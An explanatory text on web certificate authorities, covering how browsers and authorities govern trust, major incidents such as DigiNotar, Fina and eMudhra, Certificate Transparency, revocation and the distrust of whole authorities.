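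The trust model does not fully explain PGP's low uptake, because encrypted email of every kind has had comparatively little public use. S/MIME, the rival standard that relies on certificate authorities, has succeeded mainly inside companies and governments, where technical staff can choose the software and set it up for everyone. PGP's low uptake is therefore weak evidence that authorities are better in general. The case for them is stronger on the web, where a shopper may have no chain of acquaintances leading to the owner of an unfamiliar shop and will not wait a week while friends look for one.

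An even simpler alternative needs no third party. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, usually shows the user an unknown computer's key on the first visit and asks whether to accept it. If the user accepts, SSH stores the key and checks against that copy on every later visit. The user has to assume that no attacker interfered with the first connection. That may be reasonable for an engineer who connects to the same machine every day, but it gives little protection to someone who visits an online shop once and enters her card number.

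### Why rivals cooperate

Browser makers compete for users and certificate authorities compete for customers, yet they write common rules together and largely follow them. Grindal and colleagues explain this cooperation with the theory of public goods, which are goods that nobody can use up or be shut out of. They argue that reliable identification of websites is nearly a public good. A careless authority endangers the users of every browser and the owners of websites that have never dealt with it. A browser maker therefore cannot keep the benefits of good authorities to itself or fully protect itself from the harm bad ones do.

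A browser maker that alone rejects certificates other browsers accept also loses users, because they see more warnings and some switch to a laxer browser. If all the browser makers tighten their rules together, users have no major laxer browser to switch to. Only a few companies have to agree, since the browsers of Apple, Microsoft and Google account for roughly 90% of use on both phones and desktop computers. Certificate authorities comply because hardly anyone will buy a certificate that browsers reject.

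The Forum began for more self-interested reasons. One interviewee told Grindal and colleagues that for about the first ten years, authorities issued certificates under no rules. In 2005 Comodo, then one of the largest authorities, initiated a meeting in New York. A participant recalled that its ostensible purpose was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs", the cheap domain-validated certificates that were undercutting established firms. The plan failed, but the meeting grew into the Forum, which produced rules for extended validation in 2007. It adopted the Baseline Requirements for ordinary certificates in November 2011, a few months after a break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar had alarmed the industry.

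A proposal passes if it wins a majority of the browser makers and two-thirds of the authorities that vote. Of 192 ballots since 2013, 156 passed, most of them almost unanimously. But authorities' votes are poor evidence of what they would freely agree to when they know that browser makers can act without them. In 2019, for example, Google proposed shortening the maximum life of a certificate, then 825 days. All seven participating browser makers voted in favour, but only 35% of the authorities did, because they feared disruption for their customers. Apple then announced that it would impose a limit of about 13 months anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. The authorities had defeated the proposal but could not make browsers accept longer-lived certificates. In April 2025 the Forum itself adopted a timetable that will reduce the maximum to 47 days.

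Website owners and ordinary users have no vote. Grindal and colleagues consider the browser makers good proxies for users, partly because these companies are not in the certificate market and so gain nothing from excluding an authority arbitrarily. This is not quite true of Google, because the same paper mentions that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, gets certificates from Google Trust Services, among other authorities. Google therefore has a conflict of interest when it helps judge competing authorities, though that is not evidence that it has acted on it.

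Grindal and colleagues argue that governments are poorly suited to running such a system, because their territories do not match a global network and many of them are a threat to its users. The government of Kazakhstan, for example, used its control of the national telecommunications company to make people install a root certificate that let it read their private communications. Private governance has worked here, but under unusually favourable conditions. Browser makers act for billions of relying parties, have their own reasons to want a safe web, and can reject a certificate authority by changing their software. An insurer or a hospital that relies on an audit report has no comparable power over the auditor.

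### Free certificates

In 2015, ten years after the New York meeting, a non-profit authority called Let's Encrypt began issuing for free the certificates that the established authorities had wanted to eliminate. Two Mozilla employees had started the project in 2012 with people from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Let's Encrypt uses a protocol called ACME, which lets software on a web server request a certificate and answer the authority's challenge without human help. A new authority normally has to wait for root programmes to admit it and for users to update their browsers. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait because IdenTrust, an established authority, signed its certificates, so browsers could trace them to a root they already trusted.

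In January 2023 Grindal and colleagues drew a random sample of a million web addresses and obtained certificate information from 487,476 of them. Let's Encrypt had issued 61% of these certificates. They quote an estimate that three companies issued about 75% of certificates a decade earlier. The market remains concentrated, but its largest supplier is now a nonprofit instead of a business.

Commercial authorities survived by concentrating on organisation-validated and extended-validation certificates, which are harder to automate. Some also bundle certificates with web hosting or security services. One market research firm put the worldwide certificate market at only $160 million in 2023.

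Encryption meanwhile became normal on the web. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 27% in October 2013 to 79% in July 2023. Free certificates helped by removing an obvious obstacle for small websites, but campaigns by digital rights groups and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance also encouraged the change.

Free issuance also removes one of the temptations that weaken other gatekeepers, since an authority that charges nothing loses no fee when it rejects an applicant. But it also has no fees to pay for human checks, so Let's Encrypt attests only that the applicant controls the domain, which software can verify.

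Automation seems to have made that narrow attestation more reliable. According to a 2018 study that Grindal and colleagues cite, more than 12% of the certificates issued in 2012 contained errors or broke the rules, compared with 0.02% in 2017. The three largest issuers, including Let's Encrypt, had signed 80% of the certificates and made almost no mistakes. The rules also became stricter in those years, so it is hard to tell how much automation contributed. These error rates would not include a correctly made certificate for the thief's copy of the bank.

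Kohnfelder expected each user to visit the directory once in a lifetime. He considered expiry dates as a remedy for stolen keys, but warned that frequent renewal would take away some of the convenience of certificates. With a 47-day limit, a website will need about eight certificates a year, which would be tedious to arrange by hand. With ACME, the website's software does this work, and the customer's browser still does not have to ask an authority for the bank's key.

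## When one authority can endanger everyone

A certificate authority can normally vouch for any website in the world, unlike a passport office, which issues passports only for its own country. Browsers would therefore accept a certificate for a bank's website from any authority in their root store, not just the one the bank chose. An attacker who wants to pose as the bank can look for the weakest authority on the list, so choosing even the most careful one does little to protect the bank's customers.

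Two restrictions reduce this risk a little. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, reports that Microsoft confines government-run authorities to government sites and domains under their own country's control. Domain owners can also list, in the domain name system, which authorities may issue certificates for their domains. Authorities have had to check this list since 2017, but browsers don't check it, so it has no effect on an authority that ignores the rules or has lost control of its systems. The same study found 14 incidents in which authorities violated the requirement to check the list, mostly because of software bugs.

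Any web certificate authority can endanger every user, whereas Needham and Schroeder's key servers divide users among themselves. Each authority that a browser maker adds to its list of trusted authorities therefore increases the risk.

### A hundred small risks

Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all 100 stay safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90.5%. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore

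1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5%.

If each of 100 authorities independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year, the chance that at least one fails within ten years is about 63%. The 0.1% is made up, but 100 is a realistic round number. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) counts well over a hundred organisations from dozens of countries in Microsoft's root programme.

The authorities are also unlikely to be equally safe. If one of them has a 5% chance of compromise and the other 99 still have 0.1% each, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Even if the other 99 could never be compromised, it would still be 5%.

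The formula assumes that compromises are independent, but one attacker can target many authorities. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody seriously attacks the authorities, and that in the tenth a capable attacker tries all 100, with a 1% chance of success at each. The average risk for each authority is still 0.1% a year. In the year of the attacks, however, the chance of at least one compromise is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Averaged over the ten years, the chance of two or more in the same year is 2.6%, compared with 0.5% if compromises are independent. The average chance of at least one is lower, 6.3% instead of 9.5%, because the compromises are concentrated in one year. Several compromises at once are harder to handle, because browser makers may be able to remove one authority with limited disruption, but removing several together could cut off many honest websites.

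The actual incidents look more like the burglaries. Serrano and colleagues collected 11 incidents in which someone hacked an authority or one of its partners, nine of them in 2011. Two of the victims that year were the Dutch authority DigiNotar and the much larger Comodo. In *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues report that the intruder left a signature on a DigiNotar server that had also turned up after the Comodo breach. An anonymous hacker claimed both attacks, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. The claim is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the signature.

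Authorities can also share an owner. Symantec controlled several well-known certificate brands, including Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, until DigiCert bought its certificate business. Poor management at Symantec could affect all of them.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it was issuing website certificates that browsers trusted worldwide, certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, and certificates for government services such as vehicle registration. Hoogstraaten and colleagues at the security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government.

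The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved on to its office computers, and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that contained the certificate servers. The first attempts to create false certificates failed, but one succeeded on 10 July. The intruder eventually compromised all eight certificate servers. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers, and someone had tampered with the logs.

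DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, after restoring an automatic check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the false certificates it found, consulted a security firm, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the incident. On 28 July it learned that someone in Iran had tested one of the false certificates. It did not promptly tell its customers or the government about the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this failure first among the major issues.

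DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. From 4 August, someone used it to intercept Iranian users' connections to Google on a massive scale. Browsers can check with an authority whether a certificate is still valid, but DigiNotar's system reported this one as valid. It did the same for every certificate it had no record of, as the standard of the time prescribed.

Investigators later used the records of these queries to estimate the number of victims. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the other addresses they sampled belonged to services that relay traffic for people elsewhere. Several people can share an address and one person can use several, so the usual figure of 300,000 users is very rough. The attackers could probably read the victims' email and use it to reset their passwords on other services.

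DigiNotar did not make the attack public. On 28 August, 40 days after it discovered the break-in, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. The false certificate had passed all the ordinary checks, but Chrome rejected it because of an additional check for Google's own websites. A browser without this check would have shown no warning, and neither would Chrome if the certificate had been for a small bank. Other websites later got a similar protection, called *pinning*, but Google abandoned it because website owners could make their sites unavailable by configuring it wrongly.

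Revoking the known false certificates was not enough, because nobody could list them all. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it then did the same. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

DigiNotar had passed the outside audits that its official approvals required. The Dutch telecommunications regulator also listed DigiNotar on its register of authorities for legally binding signatures until 14 September, 17 days after the Gmail user's post.

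Some of its controls were impressive. To enter the certificate server room, an employee had to pass through two security doors, scan a hand and type a code. A second person had to approve each certificate request. On paper, even the network's division into security zones followed good practice.

But the hand reader could not stop someone who came in through the network, and the firewall between the zones had many exceptions. DigiNotar also could not produce a complete inventory of its equipment or records of when staff had activated most of the signing keys. According to *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*, an iTnews report on the interim findings, the company lacked basic security controls.

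### Comodo and the work that authorities delegate

Comodo was breached through a partner in March 2011. Authorities can let outside companies, called *registration authorities*, check applicants' identities. If an authority's systems sign whatever a partner approves, an intruder who takes over the partner can obtain false certificates without access to the authority's keys.

This kind of breach can be easier to repair than DigiNotar's, because an authority whose own records are intact can find and revoke every certificate the partner approved. Comodo stayed in business. Its size may also have helped, since removing it would have affected many more websites than removing DigiNotar did. Comodo later changed its name to Sectigo, a change that Serrano and colleagues do not attribute to any incident.

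Delegation makes the list of trusted organisations longer than it looks. Besides partners that check identities, an authority can have subordinate authorities that sign certificates themselves. DigiCert had the most incidents in the study by Serrano and colleagues, 60, but caused only 12 of them itself. Subordinates, partners and resellers whose certificates depended on its roots caused the rest. In another 19 incidents, authorities had not disclosed that a subordinate existed, so browser makers could not have taken it into account. *Unmitigated Risk* gives the example of the Turkish authority TÜRKTRUST, which issued a certificate that let its holder sign other certificates. Someone later used it to impersonate Google's websites.

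### What went wrong in 379 incidents

The DigiNotar and Comodo incidents are famous partly because they were unusual. To find out what goes wrong more often, Serrano and colleagues read more than 1,300 entries in Mozilla's public bug tracker, where people report problems with authorities. They discarded entries that didn't involve an authority's failure, or where the evidence was insufficient or disputed, which left 348 incidents. They found another 31 in the Mozilla and Google security blogs, academic research, authorities' own disclosures and similar sources. Apart from one case in 2001, the incidents date from 2008 to early 2019.

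| Main cause | Incidents | Disclosed by the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 91 | 24 |
| Ignorance or misreading of the rules | 69 | 8 |
| Business decision or testing | 52 | 5 |
| Individual human error | 37 | 9 |
| Faulty internal procedure | 29 | 6 |
| Poor checking of a request | 24 | 4 |
| Inadequate security | 15 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 62 | 9 |
| All | 379 | 67 |

Most of these incidents were much less serious than DigiNotar's. In 146 of them, certificates contained incorrect information or were in the wrong format. But 33 incidents led, or could have led, to false certificates. Poor checking of requests caused 15 of the 33, and inadequate security caused only five. Attackers could often persuade an authority to issue a false certificate without breaking into any systems.

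The business decisions included backdating certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signature method, charging customers to revoke certificates whose keys might have leaked, and selling certificates for intercepting traffic. Serrano and colleagues consider this the most alarming category, and conclude that in almost 14% of the incidents authorities knew the rules and put profit first. That figure is probably too high, because the category also covers testing, where an authority may have issued a usable certificate by mistake.

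Authorities disclosed only 67 of the 379 incidents (18%). They didn't disclose some of the others because they didn't know about them. The share they disclosed rose from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018, and to 55% (12 of 22) of the incidents collected for early 2019.

The study cannot show how often authorities fail. One entry in the bug tracker may concern a single certificate or thousands, and an authority with millions of customers has more opportunities to appear there than one with 200. Recorded incidents rose from two in 2013 to 135 in 2017. Serrano and colleagues think this increase points to chronic difficulties at the authorities, but acknowledge that new rules and better detection tools exposed more problems. Since most of the data came from Mozilla, the study probably also misses failures at authorities that only other browser makers trust.

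### Averages and the weakest authorities

Errors in individual certificates are easier to count. The error rates for 2012 and 2017 that Grindal and colleagues cite come from *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar and colleagues, 2018). Kumar and colleagues turned the written rules into 224 automatic tests, in a program now called ZLint, and ran it on 240 million certificates.

Much of the fall in the error rate came from growth in the total number of certificates issued. The total grew 44-fold, largely because of Let's Encrypt, while the number of faulty certificates issued each year fell to about a twelfth, from 287,454 to 23,207. If the total had stayed at its 2012 level, 23,207 faulty certificates would have been 1% of it instead of 0.02%.

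Careful work by the largest authorities also does little to protect anyone from the worst ones. Kumar and colleagues found that 60% of the intermediate issuers that browsers trusted had broken the rules in at least a tenth of their certificates. Besides some authorities that had recently lost browsers' trust, 38 organisations broke the rules in at least nine-tenths of theirs.

Many of these errors, such as a badly formatted field, were harmless in themselves, but Kumar and colleagues argue that they are a reasonable sign of poor management. But a correctly formatted false certificate would pass every ZLint test.

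Authorities still overlook problems of this kind. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish authority, reported that Google's Chrome root programme contacted it on 10 July 2026 about subordinate authority certificates that did not meet Chrome's requirements. Google had noticed the problem before Firmaprofesional, whose own review then confirmed seven non-compliant certificates. This single case does not show how common these errors are overall.

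### How Certificate Transparency works

Google could have found the false certificate for its websites much sooner if DigiNotar had been obliged to publish every certificate it issued. The attack prompted the creation of *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that makes this possible. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs, run by different organisations.
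2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a commitment to add the certificate to the public record.
3. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the timestamps when it connects to the website. Many modern browsers reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Programs called *monitors* read the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates for their names.
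6. An owner who did not ask for a certificate can complain to the authority and the browser makers, who can then block it.

The logs are *append-only*, which means an operator can add certificates but cannot remove or change old ones without being caught. This depends on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software computes from data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

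Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator computes a fingerprint for each, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. Repeating this step reduces the eight fingerprints to four, then two, then one. The operator signs and publishes the final fingerprint, which depends on all eight certificates.

To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three other fingerprints: one for the certificate next to it, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half of the log. Anyone can combine these with the certificate's own fingerprint and check that the result matches the published fingerprint. This *proof of inclusion* grows by only one fingerprint each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30.

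A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so monitors have to compare the final fingerprints they receive.

None of this prevents an authority from issuing a false certificate. The log operator does not check whether the bank asked for it. An intruder can also keep a false certificate out of the logs. A browser that requires timestamps will then reject it, but other software may not. Serrano and colleagues point out that the system also relies on domain owners to watch for false certificates. A large company can pay someone to do this, but the owner of a small shop may never have heard of the logs.

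Early detection can still prevent harm. The last trace of the intruder in DigiNotar's network dates from 24 July 2011, and the mass interception began on 4 August. If the false Google certificate had been in a public log, Google would have had at least 11 days to find and block it before the mass interception.

### The Fina certificates

In September 2025, an outsider reported three certificates from the Croatian authority Fina that included the internet address 1.1.1.1 (Zhang, *Incident Report*, 2025, a message to a public Mozilla discussion list). Cloudflare uses this address for a service that looks up website names for millions of devices, and it had not asked Fina for a certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve such certificates, the first from February 2024.

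Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address. They carried the name of a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina also said the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its private key, access to the victim's internet traffic and a victim whose software trusted Fina.

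Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour. The other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months, and Fina revoked the last three only after Zhang's report. In Fina's own account, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic writes that Microsoft had told the authority about the problem. Cloudflare had also contacted Fina directly. After Cloudflare began to respond, Microsoft took about nine hours to start blocking the certificates, and Fina had revoked them all within 18 hours.

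Anyone could have found the certificates in public logs, but about a year and a half passed between the first one and Zhang's report. Cloudflare was in a better position than almost anyone to find them, since it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. It gave three reasons for missing them: its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, it had not filtered the alerts well enough for staff to keep up, and because there were so many alerts, it had not turned them on for all its own domains. It also misjudged two private reports about the certificates before noticing a public one.

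Even the logging was partly luck. Most browsers require proof that a certificate is in the logs, but most software that looks up website names does not. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, such software could still have accepted them, and Zhang would have had no log entries to find.

Fina also shows that an authority's small size does little to limit the danger. *Unmitigated Risk* estimated that Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates, while the organisation behind Let's Encrypt accounted for nearly half of all certificates in the logs. Apple, Mozilla and Google did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Users of Windows software that relied on Microsoft's list were therefore exposed to an authority most of them had probably never heard of. *Unmitigated Risk* warns that attackers can also search the logs for authorities that make many mistakes. Other participants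 in the discussion of Zhang's report soon found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address that belonged to Oracle and several for names containing spaces, which cannot be real web addresses.

*Unmitigated Risk* argues that auditors should have come across at least one of the twelve bad certificates, since they are supposed to review about 3% of the certificates an authority issues. But if each bad certificate had a 3% chance of being selected, the chance of coming across at least one was only about 31%.

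The blog's other suggestion, shorter certificate lifetimes, would have worked even if nobody had been watching. Fina's certificates were valid for a year. Let's Encrypt's certificates for numerical addresses last only about six days. With the same limit, the certificate that Fina issued on 24 May 2025 would have expired by the end of that month. Instead, it remained valid until Fina revoked it on 4 September.

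## Withdrawing trust after an error

After Fina revoked its false certificates, their signatures were still valid, so software that checked only the signatures would have kept accepting them. Revocation is a separate statement from the authority, and it protects only people whose software has received it.

This makes an attestation harder to withdraw than to give. An authority issues a certificate by sending one file to one applicant. To withdraw it, the authority has to reach everyone who might rely on a copy, and it doesn't know who they are. Kohnfelder recognised the problem in 1978. A central directory could replace the entry for a stolen key, but nobody could recall a certificate, because copies would have spread through the whole system. He likened the problem to preventing the misuse of lost credit cards and suggested three remedies:

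1. Tell all users which certificates to ignore.
2. Put an expiry date on every certificate.
3. Let a user who finds a message suspicious ask the directory whether it has cancelled the sender's certificate.

He expected one of the three to be enough for any given system. The web has tried all three, in the form of revocation lists, short-lived certificates and online status checks.

### Asking the authority

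Kohnfelder meant users to check the directory only in suspicious cases. A stolen key works the same for a thief as for its owner, so a browser can't identify those cases and has to check every certificate. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends a certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed response indicating whether the certificate has been revoked.

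When a browser asks an authority whether a certificate has been revoked, it may get no answer. If the browser then rejects the website, a breakdown at one authority can make all its customers' sites unreachable. If it loads the site anyway, the check fails against the attacker it is meant to stop, because someone who can intercept a customer's connection to her bank can often block the browser's request to the authority too. Browsers mostly loaded the site anyway. The checks also slowed down page loading and told the authority which sites people were visiting.

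A website can instead collect a recent signed answer and send it along with its certificate. But a thief with a stolen key will leave the answer out, and a browser that doesn't require one will still accept the certificate.

Online checks have since become much less important. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, notes that the CA/Browser Forum had made OCSP support optional for authorities two years earlier.

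### Lists that browser makers deliver

Each authority also publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked. Kohnfelder thought such lists would work unless the system was enormous, because he assumed stolen keys would be rare. He added that only the network's nodes would need to keep the list, not every user.

The web is too large for a browser to download every authority's revocation list before it opens a page. Browser makers instead gather revocations centrally and send them to users' browsers in the background, roughly as Kohnfelder suggested for the nodes. Chrome receives lists called CRLSets. Firefox has used OneCRL for intermediate certificates since 2015, and now also uses CRLite for website certificates.

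In October 2026, a failure at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, severely tested these lists. A private key should be a random number far too large to guess. According to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*, eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were numbers smaller than 256, and one was 4. A computer could try every possibility in an instant. Six of the eight keys could sign certificates for any website. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) describes how the researcher who reported the problem proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight keys.

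Jackson reports in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Firefox and Chrome users did not have to update or restart their browsers.

Each of the six website-signing keys had two certificates, one under eMudhra's own root and one from another authority, Sectigo, according to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026). Removing eMudhra's root would therefore have left the keys trusted through Sectigo. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which covered every certificate that used them.

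Much other software doesn't receive these lists. On Apple's computers, some command-line tools for fetching files could still accept the certificates until a later software update. Developers had to rebuild programs written in the Go language with a corrected version of Go. Jackson advised operators of other software to act unless it reliably checked for revocation and rejected a certificate when the check got no answer. The security consultant Lukasz Olejnik warned in *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026) that millions of older devices might remain at risk for years, or forever.

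### Letting certificates expire

Expiry requires no message, so it works even on a device that never receives a revocation list, provided the device's clock is right. The maximum life of a website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027. It will fall to 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to *Upcoming PKI and Browser Root Store Changes* by Rivera, Nelson and Smith.

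If a thief copies a website's private key on a random day in the life of its certificate and nobody notices, he can use the certificate for half its lifetime on average. That was 199 days under the old limit on certificate lifetimes. It is 100 days now and will be less than 24 from 2029, if the website changes its key at each renewal.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would not have solved the eMudhra problem, because the limits apply to website certificates and not to the intermediate certificates used to sign them. The weak keys had existed since April 2025, and anyone who worked one out could have signed new certificates for as long as the intermediate remained valid. Even a 47-day lifetime is much longer than the rules give an authority to withdraw a bad certificate.

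### When prompt revocation would break something

An authority that discovers a faulty certificate must revoke it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. If the website has not installed a replacement by then, visitors may see warnings and programs that depend on the site may stop working.

Authorities have often missed these deadlines. In a company blog post, Rowley, of the authority DigiCert, criticised a competitor, Entrust, for taking too long to revoke nearly 25,000 extended-validation certificates. The post also describes a delay by DigiCert. In 2023 it found that 300 certificates for a device manufacturer broke the rules on format, which gave it five days to revoke them. The manufacturer needed a month to replace them, and revoking them sooner might have put consumers' safety at risk. DigiCert consulted others in the industry and gave the manufacturer the time it needed.

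A larger case, involving DigiCert, followed in July 2024. An applicant can prove control of a domain by putting a random value from the authority in the domain name system. If the value becomes part of a web address, it must begin with an underscore, which one of DigiCert's systems had left out.

The missing underscore matters when a service lets users choose their own addresses, such as alice.hosting.example, and point them where they like. An attacker could request a certificate for hosting.example, receive the value x7k2, and register x7k2.hosting.example as an ordinary user. Once he points that address where the authority has told him to, he appears to control the whole domain. Services of this kind don't normally let users choose a name that begins with an underscore, so the correct form, _x7k2, would have stopped him.

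DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. According to BTW Media, these probably included some unaffected certificates, because the system had not recorded which entries contained the underscore. Nobody has established that an attacker used the flaw.

Faults in domain validation fall under the 24-hour rule, and DigiCert at first expected to meet the deadline. Its incident report, Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives the sequence of events in UTC:

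- **29 July, 22:36.** DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 11:33.** It learns that one customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court to stop the revocation.
- **30 July, 19:01.** The court issues a temporary order against it.
- **30 July, 19:52.** With less than three hours left, DigiCert extends the deadline for all the certificates to 3 August.

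Only one customer had a court order, but others ran telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems. DigiCert originally meant to limit the extension to exceptional cases. But so many customers claimed to be exceptional that staff could not review the claims, and the company delayed nearly all revocations. Some customers had mistaken its warning email for a phishing attempt.

Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions, because no single organisation owned the rules. The team left the decision to DigiCert and said this delay alone would not be a reason for punishment. It also accepted that some customers faced difficulties that affected critical infrastructure.

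The extra four days probably did little harm by themselves. DigiCert had already corrected the flaw, so the delay could help only an attacker who had obtained a false certificate earlier. The effect on future behaviour is more worrying, because a customer who expects an extension has little reason to prepare for a quick replacement and will need another extension next time. Critics on the bug tracker suggested that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told the customers afterwards. That would have kept the rule credible, but it would have hurt people who depended on a hospital's or telephone company's systems and had no say in how it managed its certificates.

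The authority is also badly placed to weigh the harm of revoking a certificate against the harm of leaving it in place. Its customers pay it, call it and can sue it, while the people a false certificate might deceive don't know they are at risk. DigiCert's report describes the customers' difficulties but doesn't estimate the danger to users.

Automation would ease the conflict, since a website that can replace its certificate in minutes loses little when the authority revokes the old one. DigiCert said most of the affected organisations did not use automation, though some that did still could not meet the deadline. The only improvement planned in the report was support for ARI, a method of telling a website's software to renew its certificate early. One commenter pointed out that this would not help customers without such software.

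The delays have continued. In *SHECA*, wangjiatai (2025) reported on behalf of SHECA, a Chinese authority, that it had postponed completion from its deadline of 13 October 2025 to 21 October. Microsoft, which issues certificates as well as running a root programme, also reported missing a five-day deadline. To address such delays, Mozilla has required every authority in its programme since September 2025 to maintain and test a plan for mass revocation, according to its *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. Authorities that issue website certificates must also have an outside assessor review their plans.

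### Removing a whole authority

Revocation cancels individual certificates, and the authority that issued them has to carry it out. If the authority is itself the problem, a root programme can distrust it. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) says that an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. The authority therefore has to justify its place, and Google can remove it without proving that anyone was harmed.

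Removing a certificate authority immediately would make browsers show warnings on every website that uses its certificates. Browser makers did this to DigiNotar, whose false certificates nobody could fully list, but they have usually acted in stages. In 2017, Google decided to distrust Symantec, whose many errors had affected confidence in certificates on millions of websites. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 in April 2018, and stopped accepting the rest in October 2018. Meanwhile, DigiCert had bought Symantec's certificate business and could supply replacements.

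A simpler method is to keep accepting existing certificates and reject new ones, but this requires a reliable way to tell when the authority issued a certificate. An authority could get around the cut-off by writing an earlier date in the certificate. The Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates, among other deceptions, before Mozilla acted against it and its partner StartCom in October 2016. Chrome now uses the signed timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, which the authority cannot alter.

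Google used this method against Entrust. On 27 June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress. In September it moved the start of the block to 12 November, which gave customers four and a half months in total to find another authority. They could gain more time by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off, which could remain valid until December 2025. With 47-day certificates, the same transition would end within seven weeks of the cut-off.

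In May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives much the same reasons as for Entrust, though they cover a shorter period, and sets the cut-off only two months ahead.

Google used both methods with eMudhra. It blocked the weak keys and removed the root that eMudhra had used for them. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not given convincing answers about how it handled its other keys. Google therefore set a cut-off of 16 November 2026 for certificates under eMudhra's remaining root. By then, eMudhra had decided to leave the international website certificate business. It first estimated that about 30,000 certificates would need to move, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove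 emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

### How often it happens, and to whom

Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* estimates that browsers distrust an authority about once every 1.23 years, but its list contains 14 events from 2011 to 2024, or one a year. Adding the 2025 announcement and eMudhra makes 16 events in 16 years. This count includes the French government agency ANSSI, although Google rejected only an intermediate certificate in that case. It also treats WoSign and StartCom as one event, and Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock as another, which lowers the total.

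If browsers trust around 100 authorities at a time and distrust one a year, each authority has on average roughly a 1% chance of being distrusted in a given year, or nearly 10% over ten years. That is high enough for an authority to take the threat seriously, although the risk is much lower for careful authorities than for careless ones.

Symantec is the clearest evidence that a large certificate authority can be removed. Most of the authorities on the list were fairly small, which fits the suspicion that a large one is too big to remove, but Google removed one of the largest in the world and the web kept working. The process took more than a year, and it helped that a buyer was ready to serve Symantec's customers.

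DigiCert missed the revocation deadline for more than three times as many certificates as Entrust but, unlike Entrust, remained trusted, which seems to support the suspicion that size protects a certificate authority. The two cases cannot show how much DigiCert's size protected it, though, because the companies' records differed. Google blamed Entrust for failures over several years. DigiCert finished revoking the web certificates in five days and, as BTW Media recounts, admitted to embarrassing causes, such as not taking warnings seriously if they lacked serial numbers.

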